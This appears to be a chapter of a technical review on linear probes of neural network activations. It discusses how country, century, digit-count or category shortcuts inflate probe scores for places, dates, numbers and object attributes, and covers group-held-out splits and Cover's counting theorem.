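For historical figures, Barenholtz used centuries as groups. The group-mean baseline reached an R² of 1.00, and no representation ordered people well within a century (Llama-2's correlation was 0.12). This baseline is less informative than the one for countries, because the century is the death year with the last two digits removed. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29, while the death years of all the figures have a standard deviation of about 450. The share of variance left within centuries is therefore (29/450)², or 0.4%, regardless of what a network has learned.

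### How well would a blurred map do?

The correlation is only 0.35 within countries and 0.12 within centuries. But a probe with errors of several hundred kilometres will scramble the order of nearby towns even if the network has a genuine map, so the within-country figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a blurred map with the same overall R², but no countries in it, would order places within countries.

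This is easy to estimate. Let y be an item's true value, measured from the overall mean, and let V be the total variance. The output of a well-calibrated regression behaves like R²·y plus noise with variance R²(1 − R²)V. Suppose the noise is unrelated to countries. Within countries, the true values have a variance of (1 − η²)V, where η² is the between-country share. The expected within-country correlation is then

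r = √[(1 − η²) / ((1 − η²) + (1 − R²)/R²)].

The table compares this estimate with the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

| | Latitude within countries: measured / blurred map | Longitude within countries: measured / blurred map | Death year within centuries: measured / blurred timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
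| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For death years the two numbers are almost equal. A smooth but blurry timeline would produce the same poor ordering within centuries, so the correlation of 0.12 doesn't show whether the network sorts people into centuries or places them on a timeline.

For places, the measured correlations are lower than the estimate. Llama-2 orders places within countries worse than a blurred map of the same accuracy would, but much better than a country code would. As a proportion of the estimate, the gap is larger for longitude than for latitude, and larger for the weaker representations. Errors shared by whole countries would widen the gap further, because subtracting the country means removes them. So country membership, or something that closely follows it, seems to supply an unusually large part of the decoded map. The estimate is crude, but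 the measured correlations are below it in all six comparisons for places.

### The same places without a transformer

Barenholtz also tested how much of the map could be recovered from word associations. Predictions from the averaged static vectors of the words in each name had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, depending on the embedding. The associations are partly cultural. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Although none of these words is a coordinate, a name's closeness to them correlates with one at up to 0.45.

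An averaged vector does not distinguish between places or people that share a name, such as Dallas or Elizabeth. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector per Wikipedia article from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These comparisons cover the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have such a vector.

| | Coordinates, R² (lat. / long.) | Within-country correlation (lat. / long.) | Median error | Death year, R² |
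|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

By R², the article vectors equal Pythia on places and come within the margin of error of Llama-2 on death years, but their median error on places is twice Pythia's. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places on the wrong continent can lower Pythia's R² as much as many moderate misses lower that of the article vectors. A typical place on Pythia's map is much closer to its true location than the R² suggests.

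Llama-2 does better than every static vector on all of these measures, and its median error is less than a third of the best static vector's. The article vectors have two advantages over it. They come with the right place or person already identified, which a language model has to work out from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, not as a fair comparison with the transformer. That proof holds, because decoding with an R² of 0.79 does not require a network that processes the name in context.

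### Subtracting the country

If the map consisted only of country membership, removing that membership from the activations should leave nothing to decode. Barenholtz gave each place a country code, a list of zeros with a 1 in its country's position, and fitted a ridge regression from the codes to the activations. Barenholtz then subtracted the regression's output, which is roughly the average activation for the place's country. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations, but the probe's R² fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less.

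But a new probe, trained on what remained, ordered places within countries better than the original probe did. The correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia.

These correlations can occur with an R² near zero because within-country variation is only 4% of the total variation in latitude. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that 4%, or 1.2% of the total. Anyone who looked only at R² would have concluded that no location information remained beyond country membership.

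A plausible cause of the improvement is that a probe trained on the full activations minimises total squared error, almost all of which depends on placing countries correctly. The weights that separate countries best also respond to differences within countries, which adds scatter there. Removing the country averages leaves only within-country differences for the weights to fit. The activations contain a good deal more information than the first probe's 0.35 suggested.

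This is the best evidence that Llama-2 encodes something about location beyond the country, but it does not yet show that the model encodes coordinates. The ordering could come from states and provinces, or from divisions like Scotland in the United Kingdom, and many names in the dataset contain a state. Large countries also dominate the measure because their places lie furthest from the national average. Removing state and province codes as well would show how much of the 0.55 comes from states and provinces.

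Static vectors, which capture word associations, account for part of the network's ordering of places within countries, but most of that ordering remains without them. When Barenholtz removed everything in the country-free activations that GloVe vectors could predict linearly, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same amount of variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

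Death years give a weaker result. Removing the century code eliminates nearly all of the R² but less than 4% of the activations' variance, and Llama-2's correlation within centuries rises only from 0.12 to 0.13. The blurred timeline suggests that this correlation could not have been much higher.

### Leaving out a continent

A country left out of training still has neighbours in the training set. Barenholtz therefore removed whole continents, one at a time, and pooled the predictions for the held-out places. Every representation did worse than predicting the average coordinates of those places. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on a random split. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, and GloVe −0.52 and −0.89.

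Holding out the Americas gave the worst result, a median longitude error of 152 degrees for Llama-2. This test is severe because hardly any of the remaining training places have similar longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond its labels. Latitude is a fairer test because most continents overlap in latitude with others. Llama-2's median latitude error was 3 degrees on a random split. It rose to only 6.5 degrees when Asia was held out, but to 34 degrees when Europe was held out, about the distance from Paris to the Sahel.

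The probes did better on unseen periods of history. Barenholtz split the figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the first and last periods, where the probe again has to extrapolate. The period from 1600 to 1814 has training examples on either side, and for people who died then, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe. Predicting the average death year of everyone else would miss a typical person in that period by more than 150 years. Llama-2's activations seem to place the unseen period between its neighbours, which would not happen if they encoded only unordered century labels.

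### Associations that already form a map

The two papers treat word statistics and a map of the world as alternatives, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start by observing that how often two months appear together in text depends mostly on the time between them. Similarly, nearby places appear together more often than distant ones.

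They then prove what a word embedding learns from such statistics in the simplified case of evenly spaced words on a repeating grid. Each main direction of the embedding varies as a wave across time or space. Directions with more variance have longer waves. A linear probe can recover a coordinate by adding up these waves to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave makes the approximation more accurate.

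Real places are not evenly spaced, so for the 48 contiguous US states the researchers computed the prediction numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states. The predicted patterns broadly matched those in word embeddings, in text-embedding models and inside a language model. The embedding still arranged the months in a circle after the researchers deleted all the statistics on months occurring together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry seasonal information.

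This theory explains how countries lie relative to one another, which the country-sum account does not. If co-occurrence falls with distance, the countries' directions will overlap in a geographic pattern, and a probe that has never seen a country will put it on the correct side of the map, as Gurnee and Tegmark found.

The failure on held-out continents is also weaker evidence against a smooth map, because a sum of waves that follows a straight line across Africa, Europe and Asia can depart widely from it over the Americas. A linear probe trained on part of the world could therefore extrapolate badly even if the network had a smooth layout of the whole world. However, the test on US states concerns the arrangement of whole states, so it gives no reason to think that the towns inside a state are arranged correctly.

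Neither a pure country code nor an accurate set of coordinates fits this evidence well. A pure country code would give a within-country correlation of zero, but Llama-2's is 0.35 or 0.55, depending on the probe. Accurate coordinates would order places within countries at least as well as a blurred map does, and the original probe's ordering is worse than that. Llama-2 most likely represents places as regions at several scales, laid out roughly as on a globe, with less and less detail at smaller scales. This is close to the hierarchical mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured. It contains much less information than the location of each place, which is what readers may take an R² of 0.91 to mean.

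### Numbers: the right size and the wrong value

Numbers allow a stricter test, because a decoded number is either right or wrong. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained ridge probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The correlations and R² were high at every layer, but at no layer did even half of the predictions come within 1% of the true number.

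The number of digits can act as a shortcut for predicting a number, as country can for predicting a place's location. Each length was equally common in the dataset. If the numbers of a given length are spread evenly, length alone explains 99% of the variance in the logarithm across the dataset. Zhu and colleagues could see this shortcut in their plots for the first layer of the smallest Llama-2, where the predictions formed horizontal bands because numbers of the same length got similar predictions. By the tenth layer, the predictions followed the true values closely, so the later layers do add information beyond the number's length.

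Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suspected that the missing precision was stored in another form. They noticed that wrong answers to addition problems were often off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. When the correct sum is 833, for example, a model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. Such errors are easier to explain if the model stores each digit separately than if it stores the number as one noisy quantity.

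The researchers trained a separate probe for each digit of a number. The ten possible digits sit on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The probe maps the activation linearly to two coordinates, and that point's angle gives the digit. On 200 held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. A probe using a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. For most other bases, accuracy did not exceed 20%.

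They also tested whether Llama 3 uses these digits by flipping one digit's position on its circle, which should add or subtract five. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a linear edit of the whole value. The digits evidently affect the output, but since the edit succeeded at most 15% of the time, the model may also encode the number in other ways.

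A probe can recover exact numbers without splitting them into digits. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models that have a single token for each. Their probe is a classifier that scores all thousand numbers, but it builds the weights for each number from a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, so it can identify numbers absent from its training data. It recovered held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model, and scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings. A plain linear regression did consistently worse on the same embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little of the wave pattern even though the model adds and subtracts with very few errors.

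Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this to the inner layers of six models and to numbers in ordinary sentences about cooking, medicine and dates. None of the test numbers appeared in training. Accuracy was above 90% in most settings, and the weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts worked well on such prompts but poorly on natural sentences, while probes trained on natural sentences worked on both.

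The straight-line probes had therefore understated what the models encode, because the models do not encode it along a straight line. Such probes could also understate what models encode about places. Gurnee and Tegmark tried nonlinear probes on world places, which raised R² by at most two percentage points. But only three or four percent of the variance lies within countries, so a gain of that size could be a large improvement in the within-country detail that is in dispute.

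## Holding out whole categories: the case of object attributes

Most things with wheels are vehicles, and most things that taste good are foods. A probe for either attribute can therefore score well by recognising the object's category. Object attributes are convenient for studying this problem because the categories are familiar and it is easy to name exceptions, such as a sledge, which is a vehicle without wheels, or an office chair, which has wheels but is not a vehicle. Psychologists have also collected long lists of attributes by asking volunteers to describe everyday objects, and researchers have used these lists to label data for probes for more than a decade.

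### Early probes of word vectors

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, used the McRae norms, which list the attributes of 541 objects. They trained linear classifiers on four kinds of static embedding to predict seven categories (such as "a fruit" and "a weapon") and thirteen other attributes (such as "is yellow" and "is loud"). They left out attributes that match a category almost exactly, as "has feathers" matches "a bird".

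The embedding that did best on the attributes averaged an F1 of 0.37 on them and 0.73 on the categories. The attributes had more positive examples on average (61 versus 42), so a shortage of positives does not explain the gap. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.20 for an attribute with 61 positives, so the classifiers had learned a little about the attributes.

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that categories are easier because the members of a category share many attributes. Animals have legs and mouths and make sounds, and text reflects all of this, while white things have little in common apart from being white. The norms support this explanation. For each property, the researchers found the five others that applied to the most similar sets of objects. The average correlation with these five was 0.62 for categories and 0.32 for attributes. If the explanation is right,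 an embedding carries a strong signal for an object's category and a weak one for most individual attributes, so a probe for an attribute can gain a lot by using the category.

Some of the low scores may come from bad labels. Norms of this kind count an attribute as absent whenever the volunteers didn't mention it. In a later collection of 638 objects, volunteers said that a falcon is a bird but didn't mention that it is an animal. To get more reliable negatives, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, first derived them by logic. Food almost certainly has no wheels, so every food could serve as a negative example for "has wheels". They noticed, however, that the negatives for "has wheels" were now mostly foods, animals and plants, so a classifier could get them right by telling vehicles from everything else.

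To fix this, they added near misses. They collected words whose vectors were close to the average vector of the positive examples or to the vectors of seed words such as "car", "sledge" and "ship", and asked crowd workers whether each thing has wheels. They treated words answered "yes" or "mostly" as positives and "no" as negatives, and dropped those answered "possibly".

They also compared the classifiers with a method that uses only overall similarity, averaging the vectors of the positive examples and labeling the words nearest to that average as positive. If things that share the attribute are simply similar overall, this method should do about as well as a trained classifier. If only the classifier succeeds, the vectors probably encode the attribute itself. The table gives F1 scores for some of the attributes, along with the score for always answering "yes", calculated from the class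 sizes.

| Attribute | Positives / negatives | Always "yes" | Similarity | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Is made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Is dangerous (crowd-checked words only) | 131 / 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The classifier barely beats "always yes" on yellow things, so it picked up little information about this colour. For "is dangerous", it beats the similarity method by a large margin, but most words in that dataset name dangerous things, and it beats "always yes" by only about 0.1.

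The attribute "is made of wood" shows how comparing a classifier with the similarity method can mislead. The classifier scored 0.84 and the similarity method 0.14, which would normally count as evidence that the vectors encode the attribute. Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that the vectors would not encode it, and they attributed the high score to the negatives, many of which were animals and foods. The similarity method fails because wooden things include furniture, tools and instruments, so the average of their vectors is not close to any of them. A classifier can succeed by ruling out animals and food. A large gap between the two methods is therefore convincing only if the positives and negatives come from the same categories.

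Individual words provide better evidence. The classifiers correctly labelled a sled and a skidoo as having no wheels, and a unicycle and an ambulance as having them. They also labelled the rhinoceros dangerous and the giraffe and zebra harmless. Knowing only the category isn't enough to make these distinctions. But these are selected examples rather than a measure of accuracy within categories, and the evaluation left out one word at a time, so almost every test word had closely related words in the training set. Sommerauer and Fokkens suggested splitting the training and test data by category as a next step.

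### How to hold out a group

Researchers can build a group-held-out split from kinds of objects, as they can from countries or continents. They choose the groups first, ideally before seeing any scores. Each group needs to be at least as broad as the suspected shortcut. Training on dogs and testing on cats won't reveal that a probe is detecting mammals, because both sets contain mammals.

Next, the researcher assigns whole groups to training or test while keeping the share of positive items similar in both sets. This can be hard. Suppose 40 of 1,854 objects have wheels, of which 28 are vehicles and the other 12 are furniture, toys and containers. If all vehicles go into a test set of 371 objects, 7.5% of the test objects have wheels but only 0.8% of the training objects do. If the vehicles stay in training and the furniture, toys and containers go into the test set, the shares are much closer,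 at 3.2% of test objects and 1.9% of training objects.

But in this second arrangement every training object with wheels is a vehicle. Only a few boats and sledges in the training data distinguish "has wheels" from "is a vehicle", so a probe that then fails on office chairs may have learned "is a vehicle" instead. It is better for the training set to include both positives and negatives from each of several groups. The near misses that Sommerauer and Fokkens collected are also useful for this.

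The F1 score needs a baseline that fits the test set. If a share p of the objects are positive, answering "yes" at random for the same share of objects gives an F1 of about p. This baseline changes with the share of positives, so subtracting it makes scores from different test sets easier to compare.

Finally, the researcher repeats the experiment with a random split of the same size and compares the two scores. One held-out test is not enough for this, because the probe tends to get objects of the same kind right or wrong together. A test set of 371 objects from ten groups therefore provides much less information than 371 unrelated objects, and the score can depend heavily on which ten groups are held out. Averaging over several assignments of groups makes the comparison more stable.

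### Attributes concentrated in one category

Larger datasets have made such splits practical. For *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) extended the McRae attributes to the 1,854 objects of THINGS, a collection of object photographs. They used the language model GPT-4o to label whether each attribute applies to each object, so the labels no longer depended on which attributes volunteers remembered to mention. The number of objects labelled "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335. On ten attributes they checked, GPT-4o's labels matched 94% to 100% of the volunteers' original answers.

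They then trained a linear probe for each attribute on the activations of image and language models, using random splits. For image models, they averaged the activations over an object's photographs. Their main score is F1 minus the expected F1 of guessing, in percentage points. They call it "F1 selectivity", after Hewitt and Liang's measure, although it involves no control task. SigLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, scored 50.1. The language model Gemma scored 49.8, and GloVe's static vectors scored 39.1. An untrained copy of SigLIP scored 15.4.

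Oneata and colleagues warn that these probes may have learned something other than the attribute. The objects that taste good or sweet are all foods, and probes can recognise food from its appearance. Similarly, "eats grass" applies only to some of the animals. To see how general the problem is, they used the broad categories in THINGS, called supercategories. For each attribute, they computed the largest share of its positive objects that falls within a single supercategory, and correlated this share with the probe's score. The correlation was 0.56 for SigLIP and between 0.41 and 0.59 for all models trained on images, text or both.

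Probes do better on attributes that are concentrated in one category. Group shortcuts would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that probes use them. Objects in one category look alike and appear in similar texts, so any attribute they share is easier to learn, even from a network that encodes the attribute itself. The untrained SigLIP had a correlation of 0.34, so some of the effect comes from the photographs and labels rather than from anything the models learned.

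### Five splits of the same objects

Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, tested the suspicion directly by changing only the split. They used the same 1,854 objects and four image models. SigLIP and CLIP had learned from captioned images, and Swin-V2 and DINOv3 from images alone. For every attribute they trained a logistic regression without a weight penalty, and they compared five ways of dividing the objects:

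- a random split;
- a split in which ChatGPT picked out very similar objects, such as "cup" and "mug", and both went into the training set;
- a similarity split, which put the objects with the closest neighbours in Swin-V2's activations into the training set;
- a clustering split, which sorted all objects into 100 clusters by their Swin-V2 activations and kept each cluster on one side;
- a supercategory split, which kept each of 53 human-labelled supercategories on one side.

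The target split was 80% training and 20% test objects, with similar shares of positives in both sets, but the split was as even as 50–50 for some attributes. No acceptable split existed for 66 of the 277 attributes, which left 211. The table gives F1 selectivity for each model. Its last column is the correlation between an attribute's score and its concentration in one supercategory, averaged over the four models.

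| Split | SigLIP | CLIP | Swin-V2 | DINOv3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT pairs | 43.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 0.36 |
| Similarity | 42.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 0.36 |
| Clusters | 39.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 0.12 |
| Supercategories | 32.1 | 33.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 0.06 |

Keeping near-duplicate objects on the same side of the train-test split hardly changes the scores. ChatGPT's near-duplicate pairs cover only 12% of the objects, and about 60% of objects have no group in the similarity split, so most test objects still have related objects in the training set. Holding out whole supercategories lowers SigLIP's score by 12.9 points, or 29%, and Swin-V2's by 42%.

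The split also changes which model looks best. SigLIP beats CLIP on the random split but loses to it on the supercategory split, and Swin-V2 and DINOv3 also switch order. Scores drop by a smaller percentage for the two models trained with captions than for the two trained on images alone. A plausible reason is that captions use the same word for an attribute in very different objects, but four models are too few to establish this.

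Even so, the probes keep most of their scores. The SigLIP probe scores 32.1, far above guessing, on supercategories it never trained on. A probe can evidently learn many attributes in a form that carries over from one kind of object to another, although some of the remaining score could come from detecting broader groups, such as living things or manufactured objects.

The 66 missing attributes are a more serious limitation. An attribute that occurs in only one supercategory cannot have positives in both the training and test sets, so this test has to leave out the attributes most open to a shortcut. Dropping them probably explains why SigLIP's random-split score is 45.0 here and 50.1 in the earlier study. The supercategory split therefore probably understates how much categories contributed to the original average.

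### Are clusters better than categories?

Fircă and colleagues recommend the clustering split. It needs no human labels, covers every object, and has groups smaller than most supercategories, which makes it easier to balance the share of positives. It lowers the correlation with supercategories to 0.12, close to the 0.06 of the supercategory split, and the probes score higher. With 211 attributes, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.06 could be due to chance.

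The higher scores may reflect better-balanced training data, which would be an advantage, but they may also reflect leftover shortcuts. With 100 clusters of about 19 objects each, one cluster of mammals can easily be in the training set and another in the test set. The researchers chose 100 clusters after trying values from 10 to 400 because it gave the highest F1 selectivity. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark that models can make progress on, but it works against the goal of exposing inflated scores.

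Using Swin-V2 to form the clusters may also put that model at a disadvantage, since the split separates objects that its own activations place far apart. Swin-V2 loses the most on the clustering split, 8.9 points compared with 5.0 to 5.7 for the others. But it also loses the most on the human-labelled supercategories, so the clusters can't be the whole explanation. Forming the clusters with a model outside the comparison would remove this possible bias.

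The falling correlation is weaker evidence that probes use shortcuts than it seems. When a whole supercategory has to be on one side of the train/test split, the attributes concentrated in it lose the most positive examples, or the most variety among them. Their scores would fall more than those of other attributes even if no probe used a shortcut, and this alone would lower the correlation.

### Other reasons for a drop

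Probes can score lower on held-out groups for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as the test being harder for any method. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports on probes that predict how well the writer of a text knows a language. Their average agreement with the true grades, where 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on texts from familiar collections and 0.379 on collections held out from training. But a baseline also fell, from about 0.45 to 0.34, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The baseline's fall was roughly half as large as the probes'. The paper attributes the other half of the probes' drop to probes that had learned the language and topic of a text.

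Less varied training data can also lower accuracy on a held-out category. If all vehicles are in the test set, the probe trains on fewer kinds of wheeled object, and perhaps on only a dozen wheeled objects in total. With thousands of activation dimensions and no weight penalty, so few positive examples leave the probe's direction largely arbitrary. A simple check is to train a second probe on a random split with equally few positives. If that probe also does badly, the held-out result is little evidence about whether the first probe generalizes across categories.

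The probe's offset can also be wrong for a new group. Suppose the activations for furniture differ from those for vehicles by a constant vector c. The probe's output w·h + b then shifts by w·c for every piece of furniture. If this shift is large and negative, the probe predicts "no wheels" for every office chair and every table, and its F1 is 0. It may still give every office chair a higher output than any table, in which case its AUROC on furniture is 1. An F1 of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the probe can separate furniture with wheels from furniture without them.

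Kutluozen and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They drew scenes with people and animals in two visual styles and trained ridge probes on an image model to predict where each figure stood. A probe trained in one style and tested in the other had an R² as low as −58.8. After they centred each style's activations on their own mean, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65, compared with 0.91 within a style. Rescaling the predictions on half of the new style's images raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. For an untrained network, the same procedure gave 0.01 and 0.02. The direction learned in one style was thus partly right for the other, and most of the apparent failure came from a wrong offset and scale.

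Even a correct offset and plenty of data may not be enough for a probe to work on new combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studies networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions. This is possible if only a few concepts are active at a time, but the concepts' directions then overlap, so a linear probe for one concept picks up interference from the others. A probe can learn to cancel the interference that is common in its training data. In the paper's example, concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. This new pair produces interference that the probe has never had to cancel, so a probe that was perfect in training can fail even though the network encodes every concept along a fixed direction.

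Their estimates suggest that this could matter at realistic sizes. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one needs about 20,000. Activations in many language models have about 4,000 dimensions. When the researchers gave a nonlinear method the true directions, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly on new combinations, so the activations did contain the information. An office chair is a new combination of this kind for a probe whose training examples of wheels were all on vehicles.

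A failed held-out test shows only that the probe, with its training data, did not find a direction that works for the new group. The network may still represent the attribute. Success is more informative, provided that no broader group links the training and test items. Probes for some properties mostly pass. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes for grammatical correctness on types of error that were absent from their training data. Probes tested on the same type of error they had trained on were more accurate by 14.0% on average when they read the activations at the critical part of the sentence, and by only 6.64% at its end. The difference was greatest in small and medium-sized models.

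### Holding out combinations of conditions

Neuroscientists use a more systematic version of the same test. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas of monkeys doing a task with two hidden rules, or contexts. The monkeys saw the same four images in both contexts, giving eight conditions, but the correct responses differed between contexts.

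An ordinary decoder trains on some trials from all eight conditions and is scored on other trials from the same eight, much like a probe on a random split. With enough neurons, a linear decoder could learn which four conditions belong to which context even if each condition had its own random pattern of activity, so a high score does not require the neurons to represent the context as such. Bernardi and colleagues therefore measured cross-condition generalisation by training the decoder to separate the contexts on only some of the conditions, such as the rewarded trials of both contexts, and testing it on the others. They averaged the results over every choice of training conditions. If the eight patterns were unrelated, the decoder would score at chance on this test.

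The two measures can differ sharply. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context with about 90% accuracy, but the cross-condition generalisation score was at chance. In a neighbouring area, shortly before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, and the cross-condition generalisation score was about 80%.

They also ran the test on an artificial network that they had trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as even or odd, and as greater than 4 or not. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two sets of four, and a linear decoder could learn all of them almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. This includes meaningless divisions such as 1, 2, 5 and 8 against the rest, for which the decoder only has to identify the digit and map it to its set. Cross-condition generalisation was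 significantly above chance only for the two divisions that the network had been trained on. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish a represented property from a lookup by group.

The evidence from behaviour is less convincing. Cross-condition scores for context were significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly. However, in two of the three areas, both measures dropped by nearly the same amount on average (about 0.07 and 0.06 in one of them). The ordinary scores were much noisier, which explains most of the difference in significance.

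For object attributes, the equivalent would be to train a probe only on vehicles, separating those with wheels from those without, and test it on furniture. Both labels then occur within the training category, so the probe cannot tell them apart by detecting vehicles. Holding out whole groups does not always prevent this shortcut. However, each category needs enough objects with and without the attribute, and few attributes in the existing lists meet that requirement.

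Averaging accuracy over conditions can also hide a shared code. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, people played a game in which they chased prey across a screen. The researchers trained a decoder to tell from neural activity whether the player was on the left or the right, then applied it to the positions of the prey. It was right 73% of the time for the prey that the player was chasing and 32% of the time for the other prey. A score that far below chance means that the neurons did encode the other prey's position, but with left and right reversed relative to the player's. Averaging the two scores would give about 50%, which would wrongly suggest that there was no shared code.

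### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

Properties that vary by degree allow other kinds of held-out test. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) distinguishes three for images whose properties, such as size and position, are known exactly. Interpolation holds out values between those in training, extrapolation holds out all values above a threshold, and composition holds out certain combinations of values. R² was substantially lower on all three than on a random split.

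In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes only on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. The probes, which had one hidden layer and so were not linear, used BERT's activations to predict a word's part of speech or the grammatical relation between two words. Since hard examples would lower any probe's score, Kunz and Kuhlmann also trained control probes on all examples and gave them the same hard test. The gap between the control and the main experiment measures the effect of the restricted training data alone. The studies of object attributes lack such a control, which would keep the held-out test objects fixed and add other members of their categories back into training.

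The drop in accuracy depended on how difficulty was defined. For parts of speech, training on short sentences and testing on long ones usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points relative to the control. For grammatical relations, the distance between the two words had a much larger effect. A probe trained only on adjacent words reached at most 46% accuracy in any layer on words more than four positions apart. Adding training pairs two positions apart raised this to 62%, compared with 85% for the control.

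Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that this test gave no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong, because the split also changes the mix of labels. Some grammatical relations rarely hold between neighbouring words, so a probe trained on neighbours has few examples of them to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that a negative result does not mean the knowledge is absent, but argue that false positives are currently the greater danger in probing.

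They also tried defining difficulty by a standard probe's errors, but this was circular because the hard set then consisted largely of items that such probes get wrong. A more useful definition was based on each word's most common role. The training set contained only words in that role, and the test set contained only words in a less common one, such as "run" as a noun. Accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than on an ordinary split, and the control accounted for 11 to 35 points of that. Accuracy was very low in BERT's first layers and much higher in later ones. In the early layers, the probe seems to have relied heavily on the word's identity and its usual label.

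## When the probe memorises the items

A probe can also score well by memorising the label each item had in training and repeating it when the item appears in the test. This only requires the activation to identify the item. Kunz and Kuhlmann's part-of-speech probes seem to have memorised words this way in BERT's first layers, where they did very badly on words in an unusual role.

### How many labels a linear probe can store

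Suppose each of n training items has an activation with p numbers, and someone labels the items "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. A linear probe can fit one of them perfectly if some flat boundary has all the "yes" items on one side and all the "no" items on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of labellings for which such a boundary exists:

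C(n, p) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{p−1} binom(n−1, k).

The formula gives twice the number of ways to pick fewer than p things out of n − 1. It applies to boundaries through the origin, so a probe's offset counts as one extra dimension. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any p or fewer of them are linearly independent. The count doesn't otherwise depend on how the points are arranged.

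Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, p−1) of the old labellings allow both labels. So C(n+1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

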